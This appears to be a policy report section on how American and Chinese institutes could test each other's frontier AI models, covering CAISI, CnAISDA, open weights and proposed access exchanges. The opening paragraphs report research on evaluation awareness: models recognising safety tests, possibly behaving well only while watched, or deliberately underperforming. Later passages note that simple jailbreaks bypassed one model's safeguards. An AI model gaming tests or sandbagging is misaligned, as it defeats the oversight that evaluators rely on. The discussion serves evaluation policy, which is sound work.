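Careful procedures are not enough if a model behaves differently during a test. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, published tests of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the researchers used a test developed by Anthropic, which places a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or continued operation. They then measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Within a few months, evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American ones.

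*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, while Chow put Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus at nearly 80%. A summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro only 17%. The researchers attributed that low score to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. If they are right, the problem will grow in both countries as models improve.

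The two news reports differ on whether models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Constantin wrote that they do, whereas Chow wrote that detecting a test could allow a model to game it. The difference matters because a model can detect a test without changing its behaviour. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, said that developers' own tests "might not reflect the actual behaviour of a model" after release.

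Scores for how often models recognise a test are no easier to compare than other scores. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* counted how often models mentioned a grader or a reference answer, or reasoned about how someone had written the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did so in about 61% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. An Anthropic model scored higher than a Moonshot model in Neo Research's test, but the two groups tested different models and measured different things. Neither result shows that one country's models generally recognise tests more often.

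Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, makes a rival government's findings of safety less reliable than its findings of danger. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test and the scoring is correct, it has that ability, but a model that fails may be deliberately underperforming. Tests for loss of control are even more vulnerable, because they usually look for bad behaviour, which a model can avoid while it thinks it is being tested.

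Testers could make their results more useful by reporting how often the model appeared to recognise the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 runs and shows signs of recognising the test in 60. If it behaved well whenever it recognised the test, both failures came from the other 40 runs, a rate of 5%. On the same assumption, a second model that also misbehaves in 2 of 100 runs but shows signs of recognition in only 10 has a rate of about 2.2% in the other 90. Both institutes would publish a 2% failure rate, yet the first model might be more than twice as likely to misbehave in ordinary use. These estimates would be very rough with so few failures, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

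A rival could check such a claim only by reading the model's full reasoning or examining the model directly. Developers who fear distillation will be reluctant to allow either.

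## Who could test the other side's models, and with what access

Whether a developer grants that kind of access depends largely on who is asking. An American company might switch off a model's filters for US government testers, hesitate over a university, and refuse a Chinese ministry. Each country therefore needs testers whom the other side's developers could tolerate, and officials with the power to keep an arrangement going. In July 2026, Asia Society described an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that few of the officials with power over frontier models can test one, and most of the people who best understand the testing have no say in decisions.

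### CAISI and the other American agencies

The obvious American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and got its present mission and the name CAISI in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, cites that order as the reason for new wording at NASA. Most of the centre's evaluations still carry the name CAISI.

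According to Asia Society, CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't license a model or stop its release.

CAISI is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing evaluations. The pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models, because CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. The centre's publication list at NIST shows two more model evaluations since then, both of Chinese models.

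A Chinese developer might be wary of CAISI because of its other work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists its tasks as including evaluating "adversary" systems and developing test methods with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also gives the centre a role in securing "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A company in Beijing that opened its training logs to CAISI would have to assume that American intelligence might see them, however careful the testers were.

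Other American agencies have more authority but would be even less suitable for testing Chinese models. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, in which developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before release. The level of ability that qualifies a model for this process is secret, so American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts what they were testing for.

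The American arrangements have changed since Asia Society's analysis. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It will work with six frontier developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Giving a senior official a clear role could narrow the gap at home, but it would probably make an exchange with China harder because that official oversees the intelligence agencies.

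CAISI's most useful contribution to an exchange may be the material it publishes. In November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone compared with other tools, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Chinese testers can read the draft without an agreement.

### CnAISDA and its members

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) does not test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, describes its origins. After Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes in November 2023, some of China's leading AI experts wanted a counterpart. Several groups then seemed to compete for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai,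 along with websites purporting to represent a Chinese institute. CnAISDA launched in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one of the competing groups.

CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua University. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. A year later, Asia Society still described CnAISDA as a network that does no testing itself, although several of its members do.

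Neither the English nor the Chinese version of the document CnAISDA presented at its launch names a model, a tester or a level of access, though the document could easily be read as a request to test American models. The English version calls on the international community to keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems". The Chinese version is stronger and calls on the community to understand such systems fully. The Chinese version also proposes an international expert group on "testing and evaluation", where the English has only "assessment".

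An American delegation looking for a technical partner would therefore have to pick one of CnAISDA's members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests for extreme risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also tests models and is closer to the government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has useful experience from red-teaming with Singapore, but Washington put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. Outside CnAISDA, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also appears to evaluate Chinese models. Asia Society wants the official dialogue to press China to give a few CnAISDA members a clear mandate to test.

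The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments and registration before a company can offer a generative AI service, so it could probably make a developer open its records. But it mainly regulates online content and data, and no Chinese body has both that regulatory power and deep expertise in frontier risks. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks but can't direct the agencies that run AI policy at home.

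Asia Society also found that Chinese testers don't appear to work as closely with developers as CAISI does with American ones. That would limit what China could offer in an exchange. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, couldn't arrange for CAISI to see DeepSeek's training logs if it couldn't get them for its own tests.

### Testers outside government

Companies have the most experience testing frontier models, but they also have the most to gain from a competitor's bad result. Universities are less of a competitive threat, but they usually get little more access than a customer, though developers sometimes give more to universities in their own country. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms on its GLM-5.3 model, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*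 (2026). The article calls this red-teaming, but the result it reports is that the model found 2,436 flaws in other people's software. That measures the model's hacking ability and provides little evidence about whether its safeguards hold.

Independent evaluators such as Concordia AI in Beijing or the security research firm Irregular are easier to accept than a government agency. But they can't compel a developer to cooperate, and a government could easily ignore their findings.

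Both sides might accept testers from a third country. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is highly capable, but it has tested a Chinese model jointly with America's CAISI, so Beijing may see it as part of the American side. Singapore is a more plausible intermediary because it has worked with a Chinese laboratory.

### American tests of Chinese models

American testers already examine Chinese models without asking anyone in China for permission. CAISI's first large evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was weaker than the older GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put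 it about eight months behind the American frontier, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows most clearly how the centre works. Z.ai released the model on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's interface. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI reached the American models through their developers' interfaces, but for the capability tests it had access to versions with the outer filters turned off.

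One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and collects flags for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 collected 21% of the flags, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but didn't refuse any of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step.

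CAISI turns scores like these into a time lag with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. CAISI can then look for the American model with a similar score. For GLM-5.2's overall ability, that was GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and for hacking it was Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

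Although CAISI had the model's weights, it tried to get past the model's trained refusals only with prompts. Anyone who downloads the model can remove those refusals with further training, so CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

The assessment also disputes Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability. Z.ai placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written itself. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops Z.ai from checking the result. A third party trusted by both sides could run the test and help them find out who was right.

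CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 under different conditions. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. This was fully joint testing of a Chinese model, but between allies. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers could run only a selection of cyber tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

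Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also ran Kimi K3 ten times against a simulated company network with no active defenders, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once. One success in ten shows that the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report and 21% in CAISI's earlier one, so small differences between reports probably mean little.

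| Chinese model | CAISI's evaluation | Weights public at the time? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Yes | Behind four American models on nearly all of 19 benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Yes | Weaker than GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Yes | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | About six months behind overall, four on hacking |
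| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Not at first | 17 of 32 steps in the simulated attack, on average |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Yes | The strongest open-weight model at hacking |

GLM-5.3 had the most testers. Z.ai launched it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison needs outside confirmation. CAISI's finding supports Anthropic's account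 of the model's hacking ability, but not its safeguard figures.

Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's in an evaluation published on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai itself reported an ExploitBench score of 54% for GLM-5.3, also more than double the previous model's. Four outside groups published tests of this Chinese model within about six weeks, and their findings on its hacking ability broadly agree.

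The US government has not presented such results in a way that invites cooperation. When CAISI released its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also showed how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's models. Chinese engineers could act on that finding, but Chinese officials would find it hard to welcome a report that the US government had presented as a victory.

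Some Americans have the opposite complaint. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department argued in Just Security that international experts had examined American models closely and given China "a free pass", and that US testing of Chinese models was "slow and sporadic". According to the article, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then languished inside the government. For open-weight models, publication may therefore be a bigger obstacle than access.

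### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese groups, mainly the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, also test American models. Both have published results that American developers can learn from. Jack Clark's remark about the Shanghai results suggests that at least one American company took them seriously. But according to Asia Society, US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

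The Chinese testers have much less access than CAISI. They can't download a closed American model, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their products in China. At best, they can question the finished model over the internet with its filters on, so a low score on a hacking test may only reflect the filters. But they can remove a Chinese open-weight model's refusals and test what it can do without them. A ranking that includes both countries' models may therefore understate what the American ones can do, even if the testers try to treat every model fairly.

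When a Chinese institute tests an American model over an interface, OpenAI or Anthropic can also see every question it sends, and could keep the questions or pass them to the US government. A careful institute would therefore not use its best biology questions. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers, where Z.ai could not see the questions. Open weights let American testers keep their tests private in this way, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with closed American models.

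One exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Chinese testers can examine as thoroughly as they like. Judging by CAISI's download figures, people downloaded it more than twice as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1, so it matters in practice. But OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and a test of gpt-oss can't show what those models can do.

### What open weights leave hidden

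The American advantage is limited because an open-weight release gives testers only one finished model. It doesn't include the training records, any warnings from staff, or any stronger model that the company uses internally. CAISI also cautioned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own interfaces might give different results from tests of the weights, especially for safeguards, because a company can add filters that are not part of the weights.

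Testers also get the weights at the same time as everyone else. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. If the model had turned out to be extremely dangerous, criminals would have had three weeks to copy it, and nobody could have recalled it. During the two-week delay before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, foreign testers with ordinary access could try only the finished service. An agreement could have given them the weights during that time.

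Open-weight models, which outsiders can study most closely, are rarely the most capable. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Chinese testers who can't examine the best closed American models therefore miss the models with the most dangerous abilities.

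### What a fair exchange might look like

The simplest rule would give both sides the same access, letting an institute in each country question the other country's models through an interface with relaxed safeguards. When the American institute could already download the Chinese model, it would gain almost nothing from this access, while the Chinese institute would gain a great deal. American developers would therefore see the rule as a concession.

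A better rule would aim to let each side answer a question such as "how much would this model help a criminal attack a hospital?" with about the same confidence, even though the two sides would get different kinds of access. For an open-weight model, the testers need the weights and permission to retrain it, because a criminal can download and retrain it too. For a closed model, they need to try the product with its safeguards on and then a version with them off, in case someone finds a way round them.

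Under this rule, a company that publishes its weights would face a more thorough inspection than one that keeps them private, and Chinese developers could fairly object that this rewards secrecy. But the inspection would add little to what anyone can already do with a published model. Closed developers would give up more, because they would have to grant access they currently withhold.

The two sides could balance what each gives up by trading early access for deeper access. Nobody has formally proposed this, but it would give each side access it lacks. A Chinese developer would give American testers a model's weights 30 days before publishing them, the longest period that American developers can volunteer under the June order. CAISI's 22-day assessment of GLM-5.2 would have fit within that time. In return, an American developer would give Chinese testers a fixed number of supervised runs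 on a closed model with its filters off.

The Chinese developer would risk little, because the weights would soon be public. It might still worry that Washington would use a bad result to attack the product before its launch. The American developer would risk more, since its rivals could learn from the model's answers. It could limit that risk by keeping the transcripts to itself, or by running the test in a facility that both sides trust and releasing only the score. Neither would satisfy a Chinese tester who wanted to investigate a strange result.

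| What testers need | Americans testing Chinese models now | Chinese testing American models now | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished product | Usually available | Restricted by the leading developers | Approved accounts for named testers |
| A model without safeguards | Available if the weights are public | Only for open-weight models such as gpt-oss | Supervised runs with the filters off |
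| A model before release | No regular access | No regular access | A fixed testing period before launch |
| The developer's staff and records | No regular access | No regular access | Interviews and selected logs |

Access to a developer's records, the last row of the table, would be the hardest to agree on and perhaps the most valuable. Evaluators could learn things from the records that no test of the model can show, but the records would also contain trade secrets about how to train it. Neither side is likely to show them to the other's government, so it would be more realistic to give access to a third-country institute or an independent auditor. The auditor could report whether the records supported the developer's claims without passing them on.

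Any request for access will look suspicious at first. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that meaningful safety assessment requires access to the systems being assessed. They are right, as CAISI's own methods show, but people in Washington can easily take the argument as a bid for American technology. People in Beijing, meanwhile, can see CAISI's close cooperation with American developers as evidence that the companies have become part of the national-security state.

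American law could also restrict Chinese testers' access to American models. The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 rested on export control rules that the Commerce Department administers. Letting Chinese testers use a similar model would probably require an exemption from those rules. CAISI is part of the department but has no power to grant one.

The US government cannot promise access to American models on its own. Developers work with CAISI voluntarily, and they could refuse to admit Chinese testers even if the president had approved the visit. The Chinese government has more power to order its companies to cooperate, but its testers have less experience working inside them. Developers would therefore have to take part in the negotiations from the start, especially over who may see the model and what the testers may take away with them.
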